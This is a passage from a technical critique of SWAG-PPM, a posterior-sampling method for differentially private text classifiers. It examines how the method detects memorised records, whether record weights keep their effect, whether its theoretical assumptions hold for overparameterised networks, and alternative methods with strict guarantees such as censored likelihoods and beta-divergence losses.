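Another reply is based on the sudden spikes that Chew and colleagues found in the largest losses of overfitted networks. In the nine-digit example, a draw that missed the memorised number would produce such a spike. Because SWAG-PPM uses the largest loss over all the draws, one spike is enough to give a record a low weight.

Spikes in loss expose records that the network has memorised loosely, but the most firmly memorised records can still look ordinary. If 1% of draws fail to predict a record, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. The chance falls to 39% if 0.1% of draws fail, and to 5% if 0.01% fail.

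Eichin and colleagues' results suggest that rare records may be among the firmly memorised ones. They measured whether updates from the rest of the training data pushed the model away from what it had memorised. The updates did so for often-repeated text, which may be why the model had to see it so many times. The average effect on rare memorised text was close to zero. SWAG uses the movement that such updates cause to estimate how much the parameters vary. If a classifier behaves the same way, SWAG's draws would vary little in the directions that encode a rare record, and few of them would show a spike in loss on it. This is only a reason for doubt, because Eichin and colleagues studied 32 sequences of each kind in text generators and simulated the updates instead of replaying the original training.

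Memorisation is also hard to detect from the max-delta plot, which shows only the highest loss of any record under each draw. A memorised record has a low loss, so it doesn't appear when there is another record that the network has not learned. A network that had firmly memorised every record would produce the same low, stable values as a well-fitted one.

The injury experiment gives the developers some support. The lowest weights fell mainly on small classes, so many rare narratives still had high losses after 30 epochs, and the method found them. But Chew and colleagues reported the weights only by class size, which cannot show whether the rare narratives that kept a high weight were easy to predict or had been memorised.

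### Whether low weights keep their effect

Even a well-chosen weight may not limit a record's influence as much as it should in theory. In an exact posterior, a weight of 0.1 permanently reduces a record's influence to a tenth. SWAG-PPM multiplies the record's loss by the weight during training, which has less and less effect as training continues if the network can fit every record.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, built on earlier mathematical results for linear models. Take a problem with two classes, and let m be the log-odds that the model gives the correct class. Once m is fairly large, the loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

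w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m + ln(1/w)))

so a low weight acts like a fixed addition to m. For a weight of 1/256 the addition is 5.5. If the model can classify every record correctly, it can go on lowering the total loss by making its parameters larger, which raises m for all of them without limit. The fixed 5.5 then matters less and less, and the model approaches the same boundary between the classes whatever the weights were.

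They tested whether this also happens in real networks by training them to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 1,000 epochs, with the weight on one class as low as 1/256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. By the end, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Models with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

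Byrd and Lipton's text experiment is closer to the autocoder. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model related to DistilRoBERTa, to recognise paraphrases, using plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, the same as in SWAG-PPM's second stage. The effect of the weights faded here too, but with the most extreme weights the results took more than 100 epochs to settle. SWAG-PPM trained for 30 epochs, so its weights probably still had some effect. Its lower accuracy on the smallest classes also suggests this, although the random draw could explain part of the drop.

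Later research largely supports this. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why the effect shrinks once a network can separate the training data. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found a strong effect early in training that later faded.

Byrd and Lipton found that part of the effect of weighting is preserved by L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and by batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not help. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that how much of the effect returns depends on settings unrelated to the weights. An agency that gave a record a weight of 0.1 would therefore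 not know how much of the record's influence it had removed.

Leaving records out had a lasting effect in these experiments. A weight of exactly 0 has the same effect, but the default rule gives that weight only to the record with the highest loss. Any other record could still be memorised with enough training, and the measured ε would then look better. For example, a record with a weight of 0.1 and a final loss of 0.01 nats adds only 0.001 nats to the weighted loss.

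These experiments weighted whole classes and examined predictions for new examples, so they did not test whether a low weight stops a network from memorising a single record. They do support the developers' advice against training for too many epochs, since stopping early both limits memorisation and keeps the weights effective.

### Protecting some records can expose others

Memorisation also depends on which other records are in the training data. After measuring the exposure of every CIFAR-10 image, Carlini and colleagues removed the 5,000 most exposed and trained new networks on the other 45,000. They used an attack that compares networks trained with and without an image, and set it to misidentify only one in 10,000 images outside the training data as training images.

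With the full dataset, the attack identified 1.5% of the training images. It identified 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed images, so removing the more exposed ones should have made the attack 15 times less successful. After the researchers removed them and retrained the model, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images. Some images that had been safe were now exposed. The researchers called this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed images uncovers another.

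They ruled out several simpler explanations:

- Random error was too small, since two independent sets of 100,000 networks gave almost identical scores.
- Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as successful as before.
- The effect remained after they deleted 5,275 duplicate images.
- Adding 5,000 unrelated images with random labels did not reverse the effect, so the cause was not spare capacity to memorise.

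The effect was local. For each of ten images that became much more exposed, removing only 25 influential images produced more than half of the increase. An outlier seems to reduce the exposure of others that resemble it. If the grain-dryer report has almost no weight, a report about a grain silo may become the most unusual one of its kind.

Removing the images 100 at a time over 50 rounds, with new exposure scores each round, worked no better than removing them all at once. Carlini and colleagues concluded that defences without a rigorous privacy guarantee are unlikely to work. Their result weakens the idea that protecting the riskiest records leaves the others as safe as they were, although removing the images still cut the attack's success by more than half. The result does not refute SWAG-PPM, which reduces the weight of records instead of removing them and releases a random draw.

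Two of SWAG-PPM's developers had already encountered this problem with household incomes. In *Risk-Efficient Bayesian Data Synthesis for Privacy Protection*, Hu, Savitsky and Williams (2019) weighted each household according to how isolated it was and generated synthetic incomes. They then estimated the chance that an intruder who knew a household's income, region and a few personal details could identify it. The risk fell overall, and for the ten households most at risk it fell to 5% or less. For some households with a moderate risk, it rose by 25 percentage points, and some ended above 50%. The weighting had moved the most unusual households towards the middle of the distribution, which left fewer households near the moderately unusual ones.

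The researchers called this "whack-a-mole". They reduced it by basing each household's weight on its joint risk with other households, which also made the synthetic data more accurate. SWAG-PPM still sets each weight from a record's own loss. Its second round measures the losses again, but a newly memorised record would have a low loss in that round. The optional third round would make the problem worse, because it raises the weights of records whose weighted loss is well below the maximum.

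Language models show a similar effect. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) found that removing certain email addresses from the training data and retraining allowed an attacker to extract others. Some addresses also became extractable only after further training on similar text.

### Other ways to find memorised records

Gradients may predict memorisation better than loss does. Eichin and colleagues measured how closely the update caused by a sequence matched the direction that would lower that sequence's own loss, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For most of training, the average was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised text that was often repeated, about 0.25 for rare memorised text, and about 0.18 for text that was not memorised. A simple classifier using this and related measurements predicted memorisation better than one using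 loss alone, especially in larger models and early in training. The improvement was smallest for rare text, which matters most here. To use these measurements, an agency would also have to compute a separate gradient for each record, and avoiding that is one of SWAG-PPM's practical advantages over DP-SGD.

Curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the input changes slightly, seems less useful for setting weights. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), the average curvature over the training images rose with memorisation in a model that generates faces, but an image's own curvature did not predict how often the model copied it. An agency could use average curvature to detect that a network is memorising, but not to identify which records are affected.

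The most direct test is to train networks with and without each record, which random subsets make practical for a small file. If 100 networks were each trained on a random half of the 5,346 injury reports, every report would be in about 50 training sets and out of about 50. The difference between a report's average scores with and without it in training would estimate its memorisation, with a standard error of at most about 0.1. Networks trained on half the file have fewer similar reports to learn from, so they might memorise more than the real one would, but comparing these estimates with the weights from SWAG-PPM would still show whether it gives memorised reports low weights. For the full BLS file of 3 million records, 100 extra training runs would take much more computation, and the bureau might have to test a sample.

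## Whether the theory holds for overparameterised networks

The bound ε = 2Δ holds for a model of any size, but only with exact posterior draws and the global Δ. SWAG-PPM draws from SWAG's Gaussian and measures Δ on one file. Chew and colleagues rely on a theorem that Savitsky and colleagues proved for the pseudo-posterior to connect the measured Δ to the global one. As the file grows, the pseudo-posterior contracts to a single point θ*, the best parameters under the weights. All draws then give nearly the same losses, and the measured and global Δ converge.

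The theorem covers the case where the number of training records grows while the model stays the same size. DistilRoBERTa has about 82 million parameters and the injury experiment had 5,346 training records, so there were about 15,000 parameters per record. Even the full BLS file of 3 million records would leave about 27 parameters per record.

### Losses with no upper limit

In the theory, a record's weight depends on its largest loss over all possible parameters. If that loss is infinite, the weight is 0 and the record is excluded, which keeps Δ finite.

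For an ordinary classifier, every record's largest possible loss is infinite, because the final layer adds an adjustable constant to the score of each code and that constant has no upper limit. Raising the constant for burns by 1,000 gives every report of another injury a loss of about 1,000 nats. Raising the constant for fractures does the same to the burn reports. Taken literally, the rule therefore gives every record a weight of 0, and the agency releases a random draw from the prior, which is perfectly private but useless as a classifier.

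Savitsky and colleagues therefore replace the maximum over all parameters with the maximum over posterior draws. They argue that the region with non-negligible posterior mass shrinks to a point as the number of records grows. Their Poisson simulation shows why this can be reasonable. A Poisson mean far from 100 would make any of the observed counts almost impossible, so taking the maximum over all parameters fails in the simulation too. But with 6,400 records the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of only 0.125, so draws far from 100 practically never occur, and δ can cover the tiny chance that one does. Whether the same substitution works for a network depends on how narrow its posterior is.

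### Prior mass near the target

The contraction theorem requires the prior to give a probability of at least e^(−nt) to networks whose average loss is within t nats of that of θ*, where n is the number of records. For t = 0.1 and 5,346 records, this minimum is about e^(−535).

In a textbook model with d parameters, the loss has a single minimum and rises quadratically in every direction from it. The prior probability of a loss within t nats of the minimum is then roughly t^(d/2), ignoring constants. With 82 million parameters and t = 0.1, this is about e^(−94,000,000), so the assumption fails by an enormous margin.

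This calculation is too pessimistic for networks, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ. *Patterning* (2026) notes that λ can be much smaller than d/2. In this example, the assumption would hold if λ were below about 230.

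Chew and colleagues did not estimate λ or specify a prior, so it is unclear whether their network meets the condition. A prior centred on the pre-trained model would make the condition easier to meet, since fine-tuning starts there. Checking the condition may also be feasible. Sampling around a trained network can estimate a local version of λ, and *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that researchers have used this kind of sampling to study language models with up to 100 million parameters.

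### How many records have reduced weights

The theorem also requires that the number of records with clearly reduced weights grow no faster than √n, and that all other weights be within order 1/√n of 1. For the injury file, √n is 73 and 1/√n is 0.014. The theorem does not specify the constants, so no single file can strictly violate this condition, but the default rule clearly conflicts with it.

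That rule gives full weight only to the record with the smallest loss. If the losses run from near zero to 9 nats, a record gets a weight above 0.986 only if its largest loss across the 500 draws is below about 0.12 nats, which means every draw must give the correct code a probability of at least 0.88. To match the theorem with constants of 1, all but 73 of the 5,346 records would have to meet this condition.

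Savitsky and colleagues say that in their experience down-weighting is confined to isolated records, which are sparse. In the injury data, rare records are not that sparse. The codes with ten or fewer reports in the test half together have about 225 reports there, and the training half is similar. More data would not solve the problem, because the number of down-weighted records would grow in proportion to n if the mix of injuries and the range of losses stayed the same.

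This mismatch may be the least serious. In a well-behaved model, reducing every record's weight slows the posterior's contraction but doesn't stop it. The condition mainly keeps θ* close to the parameters that an unweighted model would find, so violating it may reduce accuracy more than privacy.

### Contraction to a set instead of a point

The theorem limits how much a typical draw's predictions differ from those of θ*. Savitsky and colleagues infer that the parameters themselves collapse to a point, which follows only if different parameters give different predictions.

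The difficulty arises in a model with two parameters, a and b, that predicts a·b·x from an input x when the true relationship is 6x. Every pair whose product is 6 fits perfectly, including (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−2, −3). With more data, the posterior concentrates on the curve of all such pairs, which has two separate branches, rather than on any single pair.

Under the standard definition, given in *The Loss Kernel* (2025), a model is regular if every small change in its parameters measurably changes its predictions (formally, if its Fisher information matrix is positive-definite), and singular otherwise. Neural networks of almost any architecture are singular. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, and so does changing the incoming connections of a unit whose output the network ignores. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking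 via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists such symmetries and redundancies and concludes that the posterior need not concentrate in a Gaussian shape.

Defenders of the method can answer part of this objection, because a record's loss depends only on the network's predictions. Parameter settings that make identical predictions give the record the same loss, so spreading the posterior across them does not worsen Δ. Contraction of the predictions might therefore be enough for the exact posterior, and some theory supports this weaker form of contraction. *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) establishes convergence for the function that a Bayesian network learns, and a Gaussian limit for a measure of how much each input matters. Its simulations used data with five relevant inputs.

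The theorem controls predictions on average, whereas ε depends on the worst record. Even in the best case, the theorem allows the draws to differ from θ* by a total of 4/(1 − α) nats over the down-weighted records, where α is the largest weight among them. If α is 0.9, that total is 40 nats, and one unusual record could account for most of it. An overparameterised network can also fit 5,346 records in many ways that give similar predictions for ordinary narratives but different predictions about the grain dryer.

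The posterior may not narrow smoothly with larger files. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the posterior mass of a singular model as gathering in distinct regions, and learning as selecting between them as the file grows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* adds that the mass can switch sharply between regions at a critical file size. Near such a switch, both regions have substantial mass, and a single record that fits much better in one could determine which has more. The weighted loss would still limit this effect if the agency could draw from both regions, but a sampler that stays in one would not capture the effect.

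### When a posterior becomes Gaussian

SWAG also needs the posterior to be Gaussian in shape. Chew and colleagues justify this with the Bayesian central limit theorem (usually called the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). With enough data, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting parameters, with variance that shrinks like 1/n. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that the theorem applies to regular models that describe the data correctly. A network is not regular, and down-weighting records deliberately makes the model describe the data incorrectly, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge.

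The amount of data required also grows quickly with the number of parameters. Katsevich (2023) proved in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* that the posterior of a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, is approximately Gaussian when the number of records n is much larger than d², where d is the number of parameters. The best earlier result needed n much larger than d³. Ignoring constants that depend on the model, the d² condition would allow fewer than 73 parameters with 5,346 records and fewer than about 1,700 with 3 million. The final layer of the injury classifier alone has about 118,000. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a Gaussian might work with less data, but the proofs don't support using one for a network anywhere near this size.

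Chew and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point. When they describe the method, they consider a file that grows without limit while the number of parameters stays constant, and say that "a single point of convergence still exists". When they discuss limitations, they say the Gaussian is generally justified when there are many more records than parameters, but concede that "a single mode solution may be hard to justify" for large language models. Their experiment had far more parameters than records.

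In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues argue that because networks are singular, the Laplace approximation is inappropriate for them. This approximation fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the loss around one optimum. Maddox and colleagues describe their method, SWAG, as a sample-based version of the same approximation. They expected a deep network's posterior to converge to "something very non-Gaussian" even with infinite data, with connected high-probability regions surrounded by gorges.

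### How a record can move the Gaussian

A record's loss limits its effect on an exact posterior because the other records' terms cancel in the proof that ε = 2Δ. These terms do not cancel between two Gaussians fitted to training paths. Removing a record changes the path and therefore SWAG's mean and covariance. The protection depends on how far the Gaussian moves relative to its spread, which SWAG-PPM does not measure.

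A very small movement in each parameter can add up. Suppose the covariance is diagonal and stays fixed, and removing one record shifts the mean of each of the 82 million parameters by 0.001 standard deviations. An attacker who knows both means can combine the evidence from all the parameters. The total distance is

0.001 × √82,000,000 ≈ 9.1

standard deviations. This is the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, which describes protection by the distance between two bell curves that are equally hard to tell apart. At a distance of 9.1 the curves hardly overlap. The table shows how the protection changes with the size of the shift, for an attacker who starts from even odds.

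| Shift per parameter (standard deviations) | Total distance | Attacker's error rate | ε at δ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 33% | 3.4 |
| 0.0003 | 2.7 | 9% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 0.0003% | 74 |

For an ε of 4.35 at this δ, the shift could be at most about 0.00012 standard deviations per parameter. A larger shift would not show up in the measured ε. In the 0.001 case, the record could have a loss of 0.01 nats under every draw, and SWAG-PPM would assign it almost no risk.

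These shifts are hypothetical, because Chew and colleagues did not measure the real ones. The illustration may also be too pessimistic. SWAG's mean varies between training runs because the batches are random, and an attacker who doesn't know the batches would have to distinguish the record's effect from that variation. This could provide considerable protection, but there is no proof of how much. DP-SGD avoids the problem because its clipping limits a record's effect on all the parameters together.

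An agency could test this directly on a small file by training several networks with a given record and several without it, and fitting SWAG to each. It could then compare how far the record shifts the SWAG mean with how much that mean varies between runs and how widely the draws spread. In 82 million dimensions, a few runs would give only a rough answer, but they could show whether the shift is closer to 0.0001 or 0.001.

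### How closely SWAG matches a true posterior

The best evidence for SWAG comes from plots of the loss around trained image classifiers. Maddox and colleagues measured how quickly the loss rises along the directions in which SWAG's Gaussian varies most. The Gaussian was wide where the loss was flat and narrow where it was steep, and its contours lined up well with those of the posterior. SGD evidently picks up information about the shape of the region it explores.

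But the tests covered only a few directions. SWAG-PPM saves one snapshot per epoch for 20 epochs, so the part of its covariance that captures how parameters vary together spans at most 20 directions out of 82 million. In all other directions, SWAG treats the parameters as independent and estimates each one's variance from 20 values. Maddox and colleagues expected SWAG to underestimate the variance in random directions, because training hardly moves the parameters along them. If the variance is too small, the released draw contains less noise than a true posterior draw would.

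SWAG's developers tested the theory that motivates it, which Stephan Mandt and two co-authors published in 2017. Under this theory, SGD with a constant learning rate samples from a posterior if the loss is shaped like a bowl, the gradient noise acts in every direction, and the learning rate has the right value. The networks did not fit these assumptions. At the end of training, the curvature of the loss in one network ranged from −272 to 3,580, so the loss still curved downwards in some directions. The theory's ideal learning rate was at least 1 to 3, compared with the usual 0.1 or 0.01.

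The learning rate sets the scale of SWAG's covariance, which supplies the privacy noise in SWAG-PPM. In the simple cases the theory covers, the variance is proportional to the rate, so a rate ten times too low would make the standard deviations about a third of their proper size. Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing the rate that gives the best predictions on held-out data, which suits their purpose but doesn't ensure enough noise for privacy.

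For small networks, researchers can compare SWAG with a much more accurate sampler. *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks* (Staber and Da Veiga, 2022) compared 13 methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that many regard as the gold standard. The networks had between 2,651 and 20,501 parameters and learned simple artificial functions. On the first function, SWAG was among the three methods whose predictions came closest to the reference. It did less well in parameter space, where only an ensemble of separately trained networks came reasonably close.

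SWAG's draws were also far too similar. Intervals built from them should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so at most 20% of the time, and only 3% at the setting with the most accurate predictions. The ensemble's intervals reached 95%. If SWAG-PPM's draws vary too little, the largest loss among them would tend to be too low, making ε look better, and the released network would be less random.

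Staber and Da Veiga also applied a standard statistical check that scores how well each method's draws match the posterior, using only the gradient of the log-posterior. SWAG had one of the best scores despite its poor intervals. They note that this kind of score is known to be insensitive to how much probability mass lies in each of several separate regions. An agency could not rely on it to certify SWAG's draws.

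No comparable test exists at the size of the autocoder. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) mentions a study in which some Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs on CIFAR-10 took more than 60 million epochs to converge, and later researchers questioned whether even those had explored the whole posterior. Researchers therefore usually judge SWAG on larger networks by its predictions. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), for example, SWAG was competitive in accuracy with a newer approximation but worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs, with an AUC of 0.634 against 0.802 on a set of hospital records. Such results are weak evidence about the posterior, since an approximation can predict well and still have the wrong spread.

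### Mixtures of Gaussians

Chew and colleagues suggest replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture. Their example, MultiSWAG, combines SWAG approximations from several regions of low loss (*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, 2026). An agency would train several networks separately, fit a Gaussian to each, choose one of the Gaussians at random and release a draw from it.

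A mixture of Gaussians should represent a posterior with several regions better than a single Gaussian. On CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues found that averaging three SWAG models lowered the test loss from 0.66 to 0.62 nats. A mixture could also measure risk better. If only some of the networks memorise a narrative, draws from the others would give it a high loss, so it would get a low weight.

Every network would still train on the whole file, so all of them might memorise the same narrative. They would also start from the same pre-trained model, which may limit how different they become. Removing a record would still move each Gaussian, so the problem of small shifts in 82 million parameters would remain. The agency would also have to decide how often to draw from each Gaussian. Drawing from them equally is simple, but an exact posterior gives each region a probability that depends on the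 data, and a single record can change it. Five networks would also need about five times as much computation. Chew and colleagues present the mixture as future work and have not yet tested it.

### Long records in language models

The injury classifier outputs one code for each narrative, so a record's loss comes from a single prediction. A generative language model predicts every token of a text, so a record's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. A 1,000-token record with a typical average loss of 2 nats per token has a total loss of 2,000 nats. Without weights, that loss would give an ε of 4,000.

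An ε of 4 allows a weighted loss of at most 2 nats, so the record needs a weight of 0.001. If all 5,346 records were of this kind, their combined influence would be about that of five records at full weight. The default rule can still produce an ε of about 1,000 when losses range from near zero to 2,000 nats. To reach an ε of 4, the slope c would have to fall to about 0.004, and no record could then have a weight above 0.004. DP-SGD does not have this problem, because it clips the gradient of a whole sequence to the same norm whatever its length.

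Much of this drawback comes from how the method measures risk. A record affects an exact posterior only through differences in its loss between networks. If every plausible network gave the record a loss between 1,990 and 2,010 nats, adding it would change the probability of any network by a factor of at most e^20, and a weight of 0.2 would be enough for an ε of 4. The agency could get much of this benefit by measuring each record's loss relative to its loss under the public pre-trained model, which leaves the unweighted posterior unchanged. The improvement would be smallest for the records that most need protection. If a text contains a private passage of 100 tokens, the passage might have a loss near zero under a network that has memorised it and 500 nats under one that has not.

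## Versions of posterior sampling with a strict guarantee

SWAG-PPM measures its ε on one file and 500 draws. A strict version has to limit how much one record can change the posterior for every possible file and every possible network, including networks that are never drawn. Researchers have proposed doing this either by cutting off each record's likelihood at a fixed level or by replacing the log-likelihood with a bounded loss. Both methods also need a sampler that can draw from the resulting posterior, which is the harder problem for a network.

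### Censoring the likelihood

Hu, Williams and Savitsky (2022), in *Mechanisms for Global Differential Privacy under Bayesian Data Synthesis*, start from the pseudo-posterior and limit each record's contribution. The agency chooses ε in advance, and record i then contributes

- e^(ε/2) if p(Dᵢ | θ)^wᵢ is above e^(ε/2);
- e^(−ε/2) if p(Dᵢ | θ)^wᵢ is below e^(−ε/2);
- p(Dᵢ | θ)^wᵢ otherwise.

The weighted loss therefore always lies between −ε/2 and ε/2. A classifier's probabilities never exceed 1, so its loss is never negative and only the upper limit matters. At ε = 4 that limit is 2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.14. At full weight, a record cannot shift the odds between a network that gives its narrative's code a probability of 0.05 and one that gives it 0.0001, because both probabilities are below 0.14.

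In the earlier example of two candidate networks, which gave the new record probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, the odds become 3.7 to one instead of ten to one. The first network's posterior probability rises to 79% rather than 91%.

Censoring also limits memorisation of the nine-digit identity number. With a limit of 2 nats, adding the record at full weight raises the share of networks that memorise the number from 0.01% to 0.07%, compared with 99.999% without the limit. The agency doesn't have to detect the problem, because the limit applies under every network.

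A censored loss is flat above the limit, so a record whose loss is above it has a gradient of zero, whereas a clipped record in DP-SGD still contributes a gradient of norm C. The zero gradients could make a censored posterior hard to explore with a network. For example, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over the 153 injury codes has a loss of 5.0 nats on every record. At ε = 4 and full weight, that is above the limit, so every record would have a gradient of zero.

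The stated ε also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. If one file has one more record than the other, Δ is ε/2 and the usual bound of 2Δ gives a guarantee of ε. But Hu and colleagues define neighbours as files of the same size that differ in one record. Replacing a record can change the log-likelihood from −ε/2 to ε/2, which doubles the bound to 2ε. An agency that wanted ε under that definition would have to halve the limits on the log-likelihood. A classifier avoids this problem because its log-likelihoods are never positive, so a replacement changes them by at most ε/2.

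### The accuracy of censored models

Censoring alone affects many records, so Hu and colleagues combined it with record weights. They simulated 100 datasets of 2,000 values from a skewed distribution with a long tail. The largest loss in each dataset was roughly 7.5 to 15 without weights and between 2 and 3.5 with the default weights. At ε = 5, the weights reduced the average number of records cut off by the limit from 247 to 110. At ε = 3, they helped much less, reducing the number from 809 to 741.

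Lowering all the weights slightly can reduce censoring. At ε = 4, reducing the slope c from 1 to 0.8 lowered the average number of censored records from 408 to 144, and the synthetic data matched the original more closely.

The same researchers also generated synthetic salaries for 1,601 people with doctorates who worked in mathematics and statistics at universities and four-year colleges. The table compares the results with those of a histogram method that adds Laplace noise to the number of people in each salary band. Salaries are in dollars.

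| | Real data | Weights only | Weights and censoring | Censoring only | Noisy histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | – | 5.24 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Largest gap between cumulative distributions | – | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.131 |
| 15th percentile | 51,000 | 44,303 | 41,142 | 38,107 | 30,108 |
| Median | 80,000 | 80,135 | 75,642 | 75,211 | 91,180 |
| 90th percentile | 150,000 | 162,351 | 158,426 | 162,686 | 163,872 |

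Adding censoring to the weights moved the median about $4,400 below the true value, a modest loss of accuracy for a stricter guarantee. Each method produced only one synthetic dataset, so chance explains some of the differences.

### Weights that undo the guarantee

Hu and colleagues call the guarantee strict with or without weights, because censoring applies to every dataset. But their paper contains no proof for weights that depend on the whole file. In a talk of the same title, Savitsky, Williams and Hu (2024) computed the sensitivity as the largest weighted loss of any single record. This covers the added or removed record but leaves out the changes in the other records' weights. Censoring limits each record's contribution separately, so it cannot stop many small changes from adding up.

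A small example shows that this can break the guarantee. Suppose there are two candidate networks, A and B, equally probable beforehand, and a file with 63 records:

- 40 records have a loss of 1 nat under A and none under B.
- 20 records have a loss of 2 nats under B and none under A.
- Three records have losses of 0, 4 and 9 nats under both networks.

The ordinary posterior gives each network a probability of 50%, so the first set of draws includes both and finds every record's true largest loss. The default rule then sets the weights, with or without the 9-nat record in the file:

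| | With the 9-nat record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the 1-nat records | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Weight of the 2-nat records | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Weighted loss of A on the 40 records | 35.6 | 30 |
| Weighted loss of B on the 20 records | 31.1 | 20 |
| Chance of releasing A | 1.2% | 0.0045% |

Removing one record changes the chance of releasing A by a factor of about 256, but an ε of 4 allows at most 55. Censoring at 2 nats makes no difference, because every weighted loss on which the networks disagree is already below 2. The censored method therefore does not satisfy the strict guarantee with the default weights.

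Censoring without weights avoids the problem but gives less accurate results. A better solution may be to take the weights from a model fitted to other data, such as the public injury reports. Each weight would then depend only on its own record, and the guarantee would hold. Hu and colleagues already recommend choosing ε and the scaling of the weights on an earlier release of a regularly published dataset. An agency would also need to fit the model that produces the weights to an earlier release.

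### A loss with a built-in limit

Jewson, Ghalebikesabi and Holmes (2023), in *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling*, avoid weights altogether. They replace the negative log-likelihood with a loss from robust statistics, which aims to stop outliers from dominating an estimate. For a classifier that gives code k the probability f(k), the loss on a record with correct code y is

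ℓ = −f(y)^(β−1) / (β − 1) + (1/β) · Σₖ f(k)^β

where β is a setting above 1. The loss is lowest, at −1/(β(β − 1)), when the network gives the correct code a probability of 1. It is highest, at 1/β, when the network gives a wrong code a probability of 1. The distance between these values is 1/(β − 1), so replacing a record cannot change the total loss by more than that. The normalising constant can double the effect, as before, which gives

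ε = 2 / (β − 1)

with δ = 0. An ε of 4 requires a β of 1.5.

The gradient of the loss's first term is the ordinary gradient multiplied by f(y)^(β−1), which shrinks the gradients of outliers when β > 1. At β = 1.5, a record whose code has a probability of 0.9 keeps 95% of its ordinary gradient, and one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 10%. The factor works like a record weight that changes with each network but doesn't depend on any other record. It requires no preliminary fit and leaves no secret weights to protect.

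This guarantee also holds for an overparameterised network, since the proof requires only an upper limit on the model's probabilities. But the network may learn rare codes less well. A network that starts by guessing evenly among 153 codes gives each record a factor of only 0.08 at β = 1.5, and rare codes have far fewer records than common ones to make up for it. A smaller ε requires a larger β, which reduces the factor further.

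As the dataset grows, the new posterior concentrates around the same parameters as the ordinary one if the model can describe the data exactly. Otherwise it concentrates around different parameters, which outliers influence less. The convergence proof assumes a loss with a single minimum, so it doesn't cover neural networks, but the privacy proof doesn't need that assumption.

Jewson and colleagues compared their method with DP-SGD on a regression network with one hidden layer of ten units, using simulated data and four public datasets, with samples of up to about 1,000 records. DP-SGD predicted better with few records, but the new method did better as the samples grew, even though the researchers had tuned DP-SGD's settings to maximise its performance. These results are encouraging for posterior sampling, but they provide little evidence about rare classes in a large classifier. Jewson and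 colleagues also concede that DP-SGD has the stronger guarantee, because it protects every training step while theirs protects only an exact draw.

### The cost of an approximate draw

The usual substitute for an exact draw is a Markov chain sampler, which moves through the parameters in random steps so that the distribution of its position gradually approaches the posterior. Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, give the price of stopping after a limited number of steps. Suppose that, for every dataset, the sampler gives every event a probability within γ of its posterior probability. A posterior with an (ε, δ) guarantee then gives the sampler a guarantee of

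(ε, δ + (1 + e^ε)γ)

The error γ counts once for the file with the record and again, multiplied by e^ε, for the file without it. At ε = 4 the total multiplier, 1 + e^ε, is about 56, so a δ of 10⁻⁴ requires γ to be below two in a million, even if the exact posterior has a δ of 0. A few hundred draws are too few to detect an error that small. The agency would need a proof that the sampler has converged for every dataset the agency might hold.

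Such proofs exist for some simple models. Jewson and colleagues cite Minami and colleagues (2016), who give a sufficient number of steps for convex losses of limited steepness with a suitable prior. Logistic regression with bounded inputs qualifies, but the β-divergence loss is generally not convex. In their experiments, Jewson and colleagues ran a standard sampler until the software stopped giving convergence warnings, which is reasonable evidence of convergence but not a guarantee.

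For non-convex losses, the known bounds are far too large to use. Heller and Fetaya (2021), in *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, cite one in which the number of steps is proportional to

e^(32LR²) · d / γ²

where d is the number of parameters, L limits the steepness of the loss, and R is the radius of the region where the loss may be non-convex. With 82 million parameters, a γ of 1.8 in a million and LR² equal to only 1, this comes to about 10³³ steps, ignoring constants. The bound is a worst case, and real samplers may converge much sooner, but nobody can currently prove that they do for a network.

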